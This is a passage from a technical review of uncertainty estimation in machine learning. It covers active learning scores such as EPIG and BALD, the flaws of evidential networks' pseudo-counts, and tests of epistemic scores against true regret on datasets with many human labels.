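They then built three versions of MNIST. In the first, the pool had equal numbers of every digit. In the second, the digits 5 to 9 were ten times as common as 0 to 4. In the third, the task was only to tell 1s from 7s, but the pool contained all ten digits, so four fifths of it was irrelevant. The irrelevant images were labelled "neither". EPIG beat BALD and random selection on all three, and its lead over BALD was largest when most of the pool was irrelevant. It kept most of this advantage even when they drew its test inputs from the pool, without any knowledge of the real task.

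Hofman and colleagues instead varied the epistemic measure, comparing mutual information with the Brier and zero-one versions on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and four sets of small medical images (tissue, blood cells, organs and pathology slides). They used small networks, with a single hidden layer of 100 units for grey images and two convolutional layers for colour. Dropout before the last layer gave 20 predictions per image. Each experiment had 50 rounds, with batches of 100 images for MNIST and up to 1,000 for the pathology slides, and they averaged the results over three runs.

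The zero-one version needed the fewest labels on the three datasets in the main text (MNIST, tissue and blood cells) and also did well on the other three. In OOD detection, by contrast, mutual information always beat it. The many scores tied at zero hurt it there but do no harm in active learning, because only the top-ranked examples are labeled.

Hofman and colleagues explain the result by noting that the experiment measured classification error, which a label can reduce only if it might change the class the model chooses. By this measure, input B from the earlier example, which the zero-one version would choose, is a better input to label than input A, which mutual information ranks higher. The variation ratio, which ranked first in the experiment by Gal and colleagues, is the total uncertainty for the same zero-one loss, so the two results are consistent.

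These results compare the three epistemic measures with one another, but we can't tell from them how many labels any measure saves over random selection. The batches were also large. On MNIST, one batch of 100 was about a third of the total labels Gal and colleagues needed to reach 5% error. Hofman and colleagues took the highest-scoring images without correcting for near-duplicates, so part of the difference between measures could come from how varied each measure's batches were. The zero-one version still measures possible regret at the candidate itself, so it does not solve the problem of relevance.

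### Unfamiliar examples can be poor ones to label

Benchmark pools such as MNIST are unusually clean. Pools that people collect from the web contain damaged files, rare objects and material unrelated to the task. Bickford Smith and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Karamcheti and colleagues on visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about photographs. In that study, BALD did no better than random selection until the pools were substantially curated.

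Examples that a model cannot generalize from are a particular problem because they can keep high scores however many of the others are labeled. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 photographs of locked boxes, and the label is what is inside. Flexible networks trained with different random seeds may make confident but different guesses about each box, which gives the photographs high mutual information. Labeling one photograph gives the model no information about the other boxes, so their scores stay high, as with the oddities in the regression. The uncertainty is epistemic in the sense that a label removes it, but each label removes it for only one example.

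A score that is good for OOD detection can be bad for active learning. If the pool contains unfamiliar inputs that are absent from the test data, the score ranks them first for labelling. Suppose one kind of input makes up 0.1% of the test data and has a regret of 1 nat, while another makes up 20% and has a regret of 0.1 nats. Halving the regret on the rare kind reduces the average loss by 0.0005 nats, while halving it on the common kind reduces the loss by 0.01 nats, 20 times as much. An epistemic score would still rank the rare kind higher.

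Schmidt and colleagues used an OOD detector called NAC to choose images for labelling in experiments with a ResNet-18. NAC estimates how typical an input's pattern of neuron activity is of the training data. On CIFAR-10, it was one of the best OOD detectors they tested, with AUROCs of 0.91 for near and 0.95 for far OOD data, but it was no better than random selection at choosing images to label. The pool contained only ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so the problem can arise even without junk. One possible reason is that the least typical images have too little in common with the others. NAC does not measure disagreement between networks, however, so this is only indirect evidence about epistemic scores.

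Paplhám and colleagues compared the tasks across fourteen uncertainty methods, ranking the methods once by OOD detection and once by active learning. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two tasks put them in the same order:

| Data | Network | Correlation of the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 trained from scratch | 0.34 for near and 0.35 for far OOD data |
| Specialist images, such as plankton and tree species | Pretrained on ImageNet, then fine-tuned | −0.21 (median over datasets) |
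| Faces, with the task of estimating age | New last part on frozen pretrained features | 0.21 for near and 0.31 for far OOD data |

With only fourteen methods, a correlation below about 0.54 could easily be chance. Doing well at OOD detection was therefore little evidence that a method would choose useful examples to label, with or without pretraining. Better estimates of epistemic uncertainty would not necessarily help, since even choosing examples by the true regret generally worked less well than using standard scores such as entropy.

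The two tasks don't always conflict. Schmidt and colleagues designed one score for both. It divides an input's distance from the nearest labelled example of its predicted class by its distance from the nearest labelled example of any other class. An input deep inside its class might have distances of 2 and 10, which give a score of 0.2. One near the boundary between classes might have 5 and 6, for a score of 0.83, and one far from everything might have 50 and 55, for 0.91. The score is high for both confusing and unfamiliar inputs. On CIFAR-10, it beat the other methods compared in most labelling rounds, and a variant did best at OOD detection. But the labelling pools were clean, and in a pool with many irrelevant images, the inputs far from everything could take up most of the labelling budget.

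Unfamiliar examples are sometimes the best ones to label. In the two-weight regression, (3, 0) is further from the test inputs than any familiar input would be, yet labelling it removes 90% of the variance at the test inputs. Similarly, a hospital that is about to install a new scanner should label images from that scanner, however different they look from the existing data. A high epistemic score is helpful in that case because the model will soon be used on those unfamiliar images.

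Discarding unusual inputs before labelling is therefore risky. Bickford Smith and colleagues add that an input can be rare among the test data and still share features with common inputs, so its label is informative about theirs. In images and other data with many dimensions, unrepresentative inputs can also be hard to identify from their density. EPIG needs no separate filter because it scores a candidate only by what its label would reveal about the test inputs, but someone still has to choose those test inputs.

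## Evidential networks: useful rankings from numbers that cannot be read as amounts

Most of the epistemic scores discussed so far compare several predictions for the same input. An evidential network instead outputs a second-order distribution in one pass. Its pseudo-counts can rank inputs well, but their size mostly reflects a setting that the developer chose, so they are not the direct measure of evidence behind a prediction that they appear to be.

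### Training on labels alone

An evidential classifier typically turns each class's logit z_k into a pseudo-count α_k = e^(z_k). With two classes, the resulting Dirichlet distribution is a Beta distribution.

The training data contain only labels, not distributions. As Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, point out, estimating a second-order distribution statistically would require a sample of probabilities. No such sample can exist, because the true probability at an input is a single fixed value. Evidential methods therefore compare the whole distribution with one label at a time. If θ is a probability vector drawn from the Dirichlet distribution, y the label and L an ordinary loss, there are two ways to do this:

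- inner objective: L(average of θ, y)
- outer objective: average of L(θ, y)

With log loss in nats, the inner objective is ln α_0 − ln α_y, where α_0 is the total pseudo-count. The outer objective is ψ(α_0) − ψ(α_y), where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large numbers. Most methods also add a regulariser, a penalty that discourages overconfident distributions. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution, multiplied by a weight λ.

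For a fair coin, the average losses are:

| Pseudo-counts | Inner | Outer | Divergence from uniform | Outer plus regulariser, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.693 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| (2, 2) | 0.693 | 0.833 | 0.13 | 0.835 |
| (50, 50) | 0.693 | 0.698 | 1.58 | 0.714 |
| (500, 500) | 0.693 | 0.694 | 2.73 | 0.721 |

The inner objective is the same in every row because it depends only on the average prediction. Jürgens and colleagues prove that this holds for Dirichlet distributions in general. Many different pseudo-counts give identical predictions, so the loss cannot determine how much epistemic uncertainty the network should express. Adding the regulariser selects the flattest of these distributions. For a fair coin, the flattest is (1, 1), which represents complete ignorance, even after a million tosses.

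The same problem affects deep evidential regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. The network outputs four parameters, γ, ν, α and β, that describe a distribution over the mean and variance of a Gaussian. With α = 2 and the same γ, the settings ν = 1, β = 1 and ν = 9, β = 1.8 give the same predictive distribution for the outcome. But from the first setting to the second, the epistemic variance falls from 1 to 0.2 and the aleatoric variance rises from 1 to 1.8.

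The outer objective does depend on the spread, but it always favours less of it. For a convex loss such as log loss or the Brier score, the average loss of several predictions is at least as high as the loss of their average. Concentrating the whole distribution on its average therefore lowers the outer objective or leaves it unchanged. Bengs and colleagues proved this for coin tosses, and Jürgens and colleagues extended it to networks flexible enough to represent any such distribution. Without a regulariser, zero epistemic uncertainty minimises the loss for any amount of data.

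### The regulariser sets the amount

In the table, the outer objective with λ = 0.01 is lowest near (50, 50). Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, derive the exact minimum for a wide class of methods. Let η_k be the true probability of class k. With log loss and a uniform prior, the best distribution has a density proportional to

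exp((1/λ) Σ_k η_k ln θ_k) = Π_k θ_k^(η_k/λ)

This is a Dirichlet distribution with pseudo-counts α_k = 1 + η_k/λ, so the total is K + 1/λ for K classes. This total does not depend on the number of training examples. In contrast, a Bayesian who starts from a uniform belief about a coin and sees n tosses has a total pseudo-count of 2 + n. The evidential network's target is therefore the belief of someone who has seen 1/λ labels for every input, regardless of how many labels there actually were.

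Suppose a ten-class network reaches this target for an image that certainly belongs to one class. The mutual information is then about 0.05 bits with λ = 0.01 and 0.00055 bits with λ = 0.0001. The developer's choice of λ therefore changes the reported epistemic uncertainty by a factor of about 90 on the same data.

Shen and colleagues found the same pattern on real images. As they increased the amount of training data, test accuracy rose but average mutual information on test images stayed almost constant. The networks' estimate of aleatoric uncertainty also changed with λ, although the randomness in the labels did not.

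For coin tosses, a developer could fix the problem by setting λ to one over the number of tosses, which gives exactly the Bayesian answer. Bengs and colleagues considered making λ fall with the sample size, but objected that someone outside the learner would still be controlling its uncertainty. With a real network, the developer would also need to know how many training examples are informative about each particular input. That number varies from input to input, and nobody knows it.

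### Can a better loss fix this?

Bengs and colleagues set two requirements for a loss that trains second-order distributions. Average uncertainty should fall as the sample grows, and with unlimited data the distribution should converge to the true probabilities. They argued that the regularised outer objective fails the first requirement if λ is too small and the second if λ is too large.

Shen and colleagues found an error in both proofs, which treat the entropy of a distribution concentrated on one point as 0 instead of minus infinity. After correction, the claim about small λ no longer holds. But the claim about large λ becomes stronger, because the formula K + 1/λ implies that the distribution does not converge for any λ above zero.

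The simulation in the 2022 paper is weaker evidence than it seems. For a fair coin with λ = 10, the entropy of the fitted distribution was 8.19 bits after 1,000 tosses, 6.53 after 10,000 and 4.87 after 100,000. Each tenfold increase in data removed 1.66 bits, as happens when a Bayesian posterior narrows in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, though Bengs and colleagues emphasise how much uncertainty remained. The simulation seems to have applied the regulariser once to the whole dataset, while the loss in the theorems applies it to every example.

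A more general argument appears in a later paper by Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*. It asks whether any loss could reward a learner for reporting its true second-order belief, as proper scoring rules do for ordinary probabilities. Suppose the learner reports a distribution R, and let p̄_y be the average probability its real belief gives to label y. The loss it expects is

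Σ_y p̄_y L(R, y)

The expected loss depends on a learner's real belief only through the average of that belief. The ignorant and informed learners in the first section both give heads a probability of one half, so any report that minimises the expected loss for one also minimises it for the other. Therefore, no loss that compares a report with a single label can make honest reporting the only best choice for both. Two tosses of the same coin would distinguish the learners, because the ignorant one gives two heads a probability of 1/3 and the informed one 1/4, but most datasets have only one label per input.

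Bengs and colleagues also claim too much when they say that, under certain conditions, an honest report cannot even tie for best. With two classes, the Brier score of the average prediction meets one of their conditions, and honest reports do tie for best under that score.

Shen and colleagues note that the impossibility result applies only to losses that compare a distribution with a label. If a developer can construct a sensible target distribution another way, a network can learn to match it directly.

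### A reference distribution

Jürgens and colleagues propose a target, the reference distribution, that gives the size of epistemic uncertainty a definite meaning. At an input x, it is the distribution of an ordinary classifier's prediction over all possible training sets of N examples from the same source. Researchers with a source of fresh data can approximate it by drawing many such training sets, training a classifier on each and recording its prediction at x.

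For a fair coin, the ordinary prediction is the observed frequency of heads. Its standard deviation over repeated samples is 0.05 for N = 100 tosses and 0.005 for N = 10,000. With λ = 0.01, the outer objective gives pseudo-counts of (51, 51), with a standard deviation of 0.049. This is close to the reference at 100 tosses but ten times too large at 10,000.

In the general case, Jürgens and colleagues rewrite the regularised problem with a constraint on the total penalty over the training examples, which they call an uncertainty budget. The outer objective alone would remove all uncertainty, so the constraint sets a minimum level of uncertainty, which λ determines. Their theorem states that for any data source, some λ and some input give a distribution different from the reference. This is weak, because one badly chosen λ is enough to satisfy it. The exact solution shows more about how the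 two differ, since it gives every familiar input the same total pseudo-count, while the reference is narrower where there are more data.

The reference distribution depends on the choice of network design, loss and training algorithm, and Jürgens and colleagues say that it need not be the true epistemic uncertainty. Its spread captures how much the prediction varies under retraining. They also count bias as part of epistemic uncertainty, but we can see bias only by comparing the centre of the distribution with the true probability. A model too simple for the data could make nearly the same wrong prediction after every retraining, so its reference distribution would be narrow. Comparing a network's uncertainty with the reference therefore tests whether it matches the variation under retraining, but not whether it reflects the prediction's error.

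### The simulation

Jürgens and colleagues tested evidential networks on a problem whose reference they could compute. The input x was a number between 0 and 0.5, and the label was 1 with probability

θ(x) = 0.5 + 0.4 sin 2πx

They used training sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples. To estimate the reference, they trained an ordinary network with two hidden layers on each of 100 fresh training sets. The evidential networks had the same design but output the two parameters of a Beta distribution. The test inputs ran from 0 to 1, so half of them lay outside the range of the training data.

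Without a regulariser, the outer objective gave extremely narrow distributions, as expected from the theory. With a regulariser (λ = 0.01), they were wider but still very different from the reference, especially where there were no training data. The inner objective's distributions did not match the reference either. In a similar regression experiment, the average predictions were close to the reference average, but the spread was wrong.

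The comparison also covered six values of the regularisation strength λ: 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. Jürgens and colleagues measured the gap with the Wasserstein-1 distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The gap stayed relatively large both inside and outside the training range, and changing λ made little difference. Tuning λ therefore did not close the gap, even on a problem with one input feature.

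They then trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples, changing only the random starting weights. With the inner objective, the Beta parameters varied greatly from run to run because the loss does not determine them. With the outer objective, the parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data, so the reported uncertainty depended on when training stopped. A regulariser reduced the variation and slowed the growth, which makes the reported uncertainty more reproducible but not more accurate.

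Shen and colleagues report that Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin had already shown in 2023 that the loss in deep evidential regression also has a degenerate optimum and that the method's good results are probably an artefact of how the optimisation runs.

### Why the rankings can still be good

At the exact optimum, every familiar input has the same total pseudo-count, so the total can't rank familiar inputs. It can still separate them from unfamiliar ones if the network outputs large totals only for inputs like those it was trained on.

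Shen and colleagues argue that this makes evidential networks, in effect, out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors. When α_k = e^(z_k), the logarithm of the total pseudo-count is ln Σ_k e^(z_k), which is the negative of the energy score described earlier, so ranking inputs by low total pseudo-count is the same as ranking them by high energy. Some energy-based methods train the network to give low energy to familiar inputs and high energy to examples of OOD data. Prior networks, a type of evidential network also trained on OOD examples, learn to do almost the same thing.

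Two experiments support this account. On CIFAR-10, smaller values of λ always improved OOD detection, although they made the reported uncertainty on familiar images even smaller. Shen and colleagues also replaced the evidential loss with a squared error that pulls the logarithms of the pseudo-counts towards a fixed target. Detection was about as good, so the usefulness of the scores did not depend on the Bayesian motivation for the original loss.

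The account is less complete for networks trained without OOD examples. Their loss does not require low pseudo-counts on unfamiliar inputs, so their scores on those inputs depend on how the network happens to extrapolate. One such method, belief matching, failed to distinguish familiar regions from unfamiliar ones in a test with two-dimensional data, but it was among the best detectors on CIFAR-10.

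Jürgens and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that the scores act as density estimates in feature space. They present it as a hypothesis that needs more research. Posterior networks build the idea in explicitly by setting

α_k = 1 + N_k · p(z | k)

where N_k is the number of training examples in class k and p(z | k) is the estimated density of that class at the input's position z in feature space. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, this avoids a weakness of prior networks, whose performance depends on how well the OOD examples used in training represent those met later.

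Shen and colleagues compared these methods with networks trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROCs, using mutual information as the score, were:

| Method | House numbers | Clothing | TinyImageNet | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief matching | 0.975 | 0.936 | 0.874 | 0.988 |
| Original evidential network | 0.962 | 0.903 | 0.863 | 0.987 |
| Posterior network | 0.944 | 0.898 | 0.863 | 0.968 |
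| Natural posterior network | 0.178 | 0.210 | 0.263 | 0.149 |
| Prior network | 0.726 | 0.798 | 0.740 | 0.776 |
| Ensemble distillation | 0.958 | 0.927 | 0.890 | 0.957 |
| Bootstrap distillation | 0.972 | 0.944 | 0.896 | 0.982 |

An explicit density model did not improve on belief matching. Shen and colleagues plotted a posterior network's feature space and found that the density was low away from the training images, as intended, but that the network had placed OOD images in the same region as familiar ones. The natural posterior network, which uses a single density model for all classes, ranked most OOD images below familiar ones when scored by mutual information. Scoring by the entropy of its Dirichlet distribution instead raised the AUROCs to between 0.55 and 0.70, so even the ranking can depend heavily on how one summarises the distribution.

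The prior network did poorly even though it had trained on OOD examples. Shen and colleagues traced some of the conflicting results for this method to batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal values, and found that removing it improved detection.

### Giving the network a real target

The last two rows of the table use distillation, in which one network learns to imitate the predictions of many. Shen and colleagues propose bootstrap distillation as a fix. They train 100 classifiers, each on a random 80% of the training data. An evidential network then learns, for each input, the Dirichlet distribution that best fits the 100 predictions. Training takes far more computation, but the final network still needs only one pass per input.

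This gives the pseudo-counts a target that depends on the data. In their experiments, epistemic uncertainty fell steadily as the training set grew, which did not happen with the other evidential methods. Ranking improved less. Bootstrap distillation averaged 0.949 over the four OOD datasets, compared with 0.943 for belief matching. Distillation helped more when the models were trained on CIFAR-100, where imitating an ensemble averaged 0.757, compared with 0.706 for belief matching.

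Bootstrap distillation should not be expected to reproduce the reference distribution exactly, even though that idea inspired it. Subsets containing 80% of the same data overlap heavily, so their predictions vary less than predictions from fresh datasets. For a coin, the variance between such subsets is

(1 − 0.8)/0.8 = 0.25

times the variance between fresh samples of the full size, so the spread is only half as wide as it should be. A correction is easy for a coin, but harder for neural networks, whose random starting weights add variation of their own.

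### How defenders of the approach have replied

Researchers working on evidential methods now mostly accept that the uncertainty these methods produce does not faithfully measure missing data. In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) defend the approach as a generalised form of Bayesian inference. In their version of the Bayesian update, each label adds τ instead of 1 to the pseudo-count of its class, where τ corresponds to 1/λ. They also distinguish uncertainty about the class probabilities from uncertainty about the network's weights, and say that evidential networks express only uncertainty about the class probabilities, since they use a single set of weights.

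This defence explains the form of the loss but not how to choose τ, and with λ = 0.0001 each label would count as 10,000 labels. Liu and colleagues agree with the critics that the uncertainty does not vanish with unlimited data.

Some papers keep the method but drop the quantitative claim. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates how relevant search results are from users' clicks, treats evidential learning as a heuristic. It combines an entropy regulariser with early stopping to keep the distribution from collapsing to a point. The resulting score can be useful, but its size depends on the stopping time as well as on λ. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) addresses a different problem, in which certain activation functions can stop the network from learning. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) reports a general conclusion that evidential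 learning is unsuitable for properly quantifying epistemic uncertainty.

In *Decoupling Is Not Identification*, Wang (2026) tested whether pseudo-counts reflect the amount of training data. Wang trained a small network to predict the next character in *Moby-Dick* from the previous eight, and could count exactly how often each eight-character string had appeared in training. One part of the network set the average prediction and another set the total pseudo-count, so the total was free to represent how often each string had appeared.

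With a standard evidential loss, the total pseudo-count did not track how often a string had appeared in training. Among repeated strings that nearly always had the same next character, its rank correlation with the true count was 0.001 after controlling for the network's confidence. It also performed at about chance in recognising strings that had never appeared in training, with an AUROC of 0.508. These results count against the density hypothesis, at least for this network, though an exact string count is not the same as density in feature space.

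Wang then trained the total to match the true counts for 80% of the strings. On the other 20%, the correlation rose to 0.201. When two strings had similar predictions but very different counts, the more common one had the higher total 82% of the time. The AUROC for unseen strings rose to 0.772.

The network still estimated the amounts poorly. Its typical error was 0.575 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.304 for guessing the same count for every held-out string. The constant guess did well because most of the strings were rare. The network beat it on strings that had appeared at least 20 times, and when rare and common strings had equal weight. But a better ranking by training support did not help find mistakes. When Wang used the total pseudo-count to decide which predictions to keep, the average error rate was 0.515, compared with 0.283 using ordinary entropy. Many errors occurred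 on familiar strings that could continue in several ways.

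## Testing the scores against the true excess error

An exact count of training examples, like the one Wang compared with pseudo-counts, doesn't show how much better a prediction could have been. Regret does. It is a model's expected loss at an input minus the expected loss of the best possible predictor, which knows the true label distribution there. As before, let L(q, p) be the average loss from predicting q when outcomes follow p. If q is the model's prediction and p the true distribution,

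regret = L(q, p) − L(p, p)

The term L(p, p) is the true aleatoric uncertainty, and the sum of the two is the model's risk. The formulas for four losses are:

| Loss | Aleatoric uncertainty, L(p, p) | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Log | H(p) | KL(p ‖ q) |
| Brier | 1 − Σ_k p_k² | Σ_k (q_k − p_k)² |
| Zero-one | 1 − max_k p_k | max_k p_k − p_c, where c is the most probable class under q |
| Squared, for predicting a number | variance of the outcome | squared distance between the predicted and the true mean |

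Paplhám and colleagues give the example of an image that is a cat with probability 0.9, while the model's predicted probability is 0.55. The regret is 0.42 bits under log loss and 0.245 under the Brier score, but zero under zero-one loss, because the model still predicts the more probable class.

### What the number means for an exact Bayesian model

We can't compute a model's regret from the model alone, because regret depends on the true distribution p. But we can take each of a Bayesian model's plausible predictions as the truth in turn, as in the scoring-rule decomposition, and average the resulting regrets. This expected regret is the mutual information under log loss and the posterior variance of the predicted mean under squared loss.

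A mutual information score, such as 0.28 bits, can be checked against the true regret. Suppose a large collection of coins has probabilities of heads spread evenly between 0 and 1. A learner who knows this but has seen no tosses predicts one half for every coin, and the mutual information is 0.28 bits for each. The true regret averages 0.28 bits over the whole collection, but the score can be far off for a single coin, since the regret is 0 for a fair coin and 1 bit for a two-headed one.

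The identity holds only if the model's family contains the true function, the prior describes how such functions arise, and the posterior is exact. Neural networks don't meet these conditions exactly. In the earlier example of five networks that all predict 0.9 when the true probability is 0.5, the mutual information is 0 but the regret is 0.74 bits.

### Human labels as a stand-in for the truth

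To measure regret on real images, researchers need the true label distribution, and they approximate it by asking many people about the same image. If 45 of 50 people say "cat", the estimated probability is 0.9. Paplhám and colleagues used three sources of such data:

- CIFAR-10H has about fifty labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.
- DCIC is a collection of eight specialist image datasets, on subjects such as plankton and tree species, with several labels per image.
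- APPA-REAL has photographs of faces, and several people guessed the age of each person.

A finite number of votes makes the regret look too high. With K plausible classes and n votes, even a perfect prediction has an apparent log-loss regret of about (K − 1)/(2n) nats. For two classes, that is 0.01 nats with fifty votes and 0.05 with ten.

Disagreement between annotators also differs from randomness in the label. Suppose a blurred photograph really shows a cat, annotators split evenly between "cat" and "dog", and a network says "cat" with probability 0.99. The network's answer is correct, but it has a regret of 1.6 nats when measured against the annotators' split.

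Still, regret measured this way falls with more data, as it should. On CIFAR-10H, average regret was 2.19 nats for networks trained on 2,000 randomly chosen images and 0.59 nats for networks trained on 10,000. A network trained on 45,000 images with a different recipe reached 0.34 nats. The remaining regret may not come from a lack of data, because this measure also includes errors from the network's design and imperfect training.

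### Two reasons to decline an answer

In selective prediction, a model answers some inputs and abstains on the rest. Its coverage is the share it answers. Researchers usually judge it by taking its average loss on the answered inputs at each level of coverage, then averaging those results. Hofman and colleagues prove that the best order for accepting inputs is from lowest to highest expected loss. An input accepted early counts at every later level of coverage, so it has more weight in the final average. With three inputs, the weights are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11.

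A model's total uncertainty is its own estimate of its expected loss, so total uncertainty is the right score for choosing which inputs to decline, and it should be computed with the same loss as the task. Suppose a model gives input A the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0) and input B the probabilities (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The entropies are 1 bit for A and 1.77 bits for B, so a model judged by log loss should decline B first. A model judged by its error rate should decline A first, because the model gives its most probable class a 50% chance of being wrong on A and only 40% on B.

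Hofman and colleagues confirmed this with a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, that predicted types of forest cover. Matching the losses gave the best order each time and made the most difference for zero-one loss. They note that poor uncertainty estimates reduce the benefit of matching. Many papers judge epistemic measures by how well they work for abstention, which Hofman and colleagues call questionable because total uncertainty is the right score for that task.

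Epistemic uncertainty becomes the right score if a model is penalized for its regret, which is its loss beyond that of the best possible predictor. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) proposes a framework that penalizes the model by its regret when it answers and by a fixed amount δ when it abstains. The best possible predictor's loss doesn't depend on the model's answer, so the best answer is still the ordinary Bayesian prediction. The model should abstain exactly when its expected regret exceeds δ. Under log loss, that means abstaining when mutual information exceeds δ, so the size of the score matters as well as the ranking.

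Two images from Paplhám and colleagues show how the rules differ. The first could be a cat or a dog with equal probability, and the classifier gives each a probability of one half. Its risk is 0.69 nats, all of it aleatoric. The second is certainly a cat, but the classifier gives "cat" a probability of only 0.55, so the risk is 0.60 nats, all of it regret. Selective prediction declines the ambiguous image first, while the epistemic rule declines the cat first. If a team can pass images to an expert who sees the same picture, the epistemic rule makes better use of the expert's time, because nobody can improve on one half for the ambiguous image. If the aim is only to avoid acting on wrong answers, the ambiguous image is riskier.

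Franc and Paplham tested the rule on simulated data from cubic curves, with noise that increased with the input. Over 3,000 trials, ranking by epistemic uncertainty gave the lowest average regret at every size of training set. Total uncertainty did almost as well with few examples, when most of it was epistemic, but its advantage over a purely aleatoric score disappeared as the training set grew. The models were given the correct prior and noise level, so the experiment illustrates the theorem but doesn't show how well the rule works with neural networks.

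### Five objectives that select different inputs

Paplhám and colleagues built a one-dimensional problem in which they could calculate the ideal score for each task exactly. The input x runs from 0.01 to 1. The true curve oscillates quickly at the left end, where there is little noise. The noise variance is 4x⁴ + 0.001, so the right end is very noisy. Around x = 0.4, they cut the density of training inputs to 2% of its normal value. They fitted a Bayesian regression to 50 examples and let each objective select the 20% of inputs with the highest scores:

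| Objective | Ideal score | What it selects |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid large errors | risk | mostly the noisy region |
| Avoid unnecessary errors | regret | places where the fitted curve is far from the true one |
| Detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs | likelihood ratio | places with few training examples |
| Learn about the weights | BALD | places where a label is most informative about the weights |
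| Improve later predictions | expected error reduction | places where a label most reduces the average error |

The BALD score in this problem is ½ ln(1 + epistemic variance / noise variance), so noise lowers an input's score even when its epistemic variance is high, whereas it does not lower the regret.

The selected regions overlapped little, measured by the size of their intersection divided by the size of their union. The overlap was 0.26 between risk and regret, at most 0.01 between risk and any other objective, and at most 0.35 for the remaining pairs. Every score was exact, so estimation error can't explain these differences. But the problem was designed to make the objectives select different regions, so it doesn't show how often they conflict in practice.

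### Do the usual tests find the methods that identify regret?

Paplhám and colleagues also tested how well the fourteen methods from their comparison of OOD detection and active learning rank real images by regret. The methods include dropout, Laplace approximations, several kinds of ensemble, feature-density methods and evidential networks. For each method, they sorted the test images by epistemic score and calculated the average regret of the accepted images at every level of coverage. They scaled the result so that 0 is as good as sorting by the true regret and 1 is no better than a random order. This is still a ranking test, so it doesn't check the size of the scores.

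They ranked the methods by this result and calculated rank correlations with the rankings from the usual tasks:

| Data | Near OOD detection | Far OOD detection | Active learning | Selective prediction | Regret ranking with another random seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| DCIC (median) | – | 0.21 | −0.06 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| APPA-REAL | 0.64 | 0.47 | −0.08 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

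The method that best detects OOD inputs or chooses examples to label is therefore often not the one that best identifies regret. With so few methods, the correlations are uncertain, and an observed value of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from roughly −0.4 to 0.65.

The regret ranking agreed best with OOD detection on APPA-REAL, where the near OOD images were faces of dolls, animals and drawn figures. But when the networks were trained on one age per face instead of all the guesses of its age, the correlations fell to 0.17 and 0.02.

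The ranks of individual methods on CIFAR-10H show how large the disagreements can be (1 is best of 14):

| Method | Near OOD | Far OOD | Active learning | Regret, log loss | Regret, Brier | Regret, zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 13 | 2 |
| SWAG (samples weights from late in training) | 11 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Variational inference | 9 | 13 | 14 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
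| DDU | 2 | 1 | 13 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Deep ensemble | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Natural posterior network | 14 | 14 | 11 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

The evidential network came first under log loss and second to last under the Brier score. Its first place came from a scaled result, which shows only how well a score sorts a network's own predictions. Without the scaling, the evidential network had the highest regret of all fourteen methods. A team choosing a model would also need to know the unscaled regret.

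DDU was the best method at detecting OOD images on the DCIC datasets too, with an average AUROC of 0.92, but it ranked fourteenth of the fifteen methods tested at identifying regret. A network can predict well on the unusual images that DDU flags.

On CIFAR-10H under log loss, the aleatoric estimate ranked images by regret better than the same method's epistemic estimate for thirteen of the fourteen methods. The difference was small for twelve of them and very large for the natural posterior network. Under zero-one loss, the gap was sometimes very large too. The Laplace approximation's epistemic estimate scored 0.97, which is almost a random order, while its aleatoric estimate scored 0.10. Its sampled networks probably almost always agreed on the most probable class, which would make the zero-one epistemic estimate zero for nearly every image.

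The aleatoric estimate can work this well because networks tend to predict badly on images that people find ambiguous. On CIFAR-10H, the correlation between true aleatoric uncertainty and regret across images was 0.87.

The same overlap explains why selective prediction ranked the methods so similarly to the regret test. On CIFAR-10H, regret made up 69% of the risk, and ranking the images by risk or by regret gave almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99. On the DCIC datasets, Paplhám and colleagues weakened this link by training on all the annotators' answers instead of the majority label, which reduced the share of regret in the risk from 59% to 37% and the correlation between risk and regret from 0.95 to 0.76. On one set of tree photographs, the agreement between the selective-prediction and regret rankings fell from 0.98 to 0.25. Selective prediction is therefore a good substitute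 for the regret test only where ranking the inputs by risk and by regret gives a similar order.

The results cover one network architecture per dataset, with three random seeds, or five for APPA-REAL. On three of the eight DCIC datasets, the regret rankings from different seeds didn't agree significantly, so the DCIC medians exclude those datasets. On one set of MRI scans, the correlation between seeds was only 0.02. For applications that must limit both risk and regret, Paplhám and colleagues define a measure, the Pareto gap, that is relevant to how well methods separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

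### Choosing labels by the true regret

Researchers can also use datasets with many labels per image to test whether better epistemic estimates would improve active learning. Paplhám and colleagues did this by replacing the estimated score with the current network's true regret on every image in the pool.

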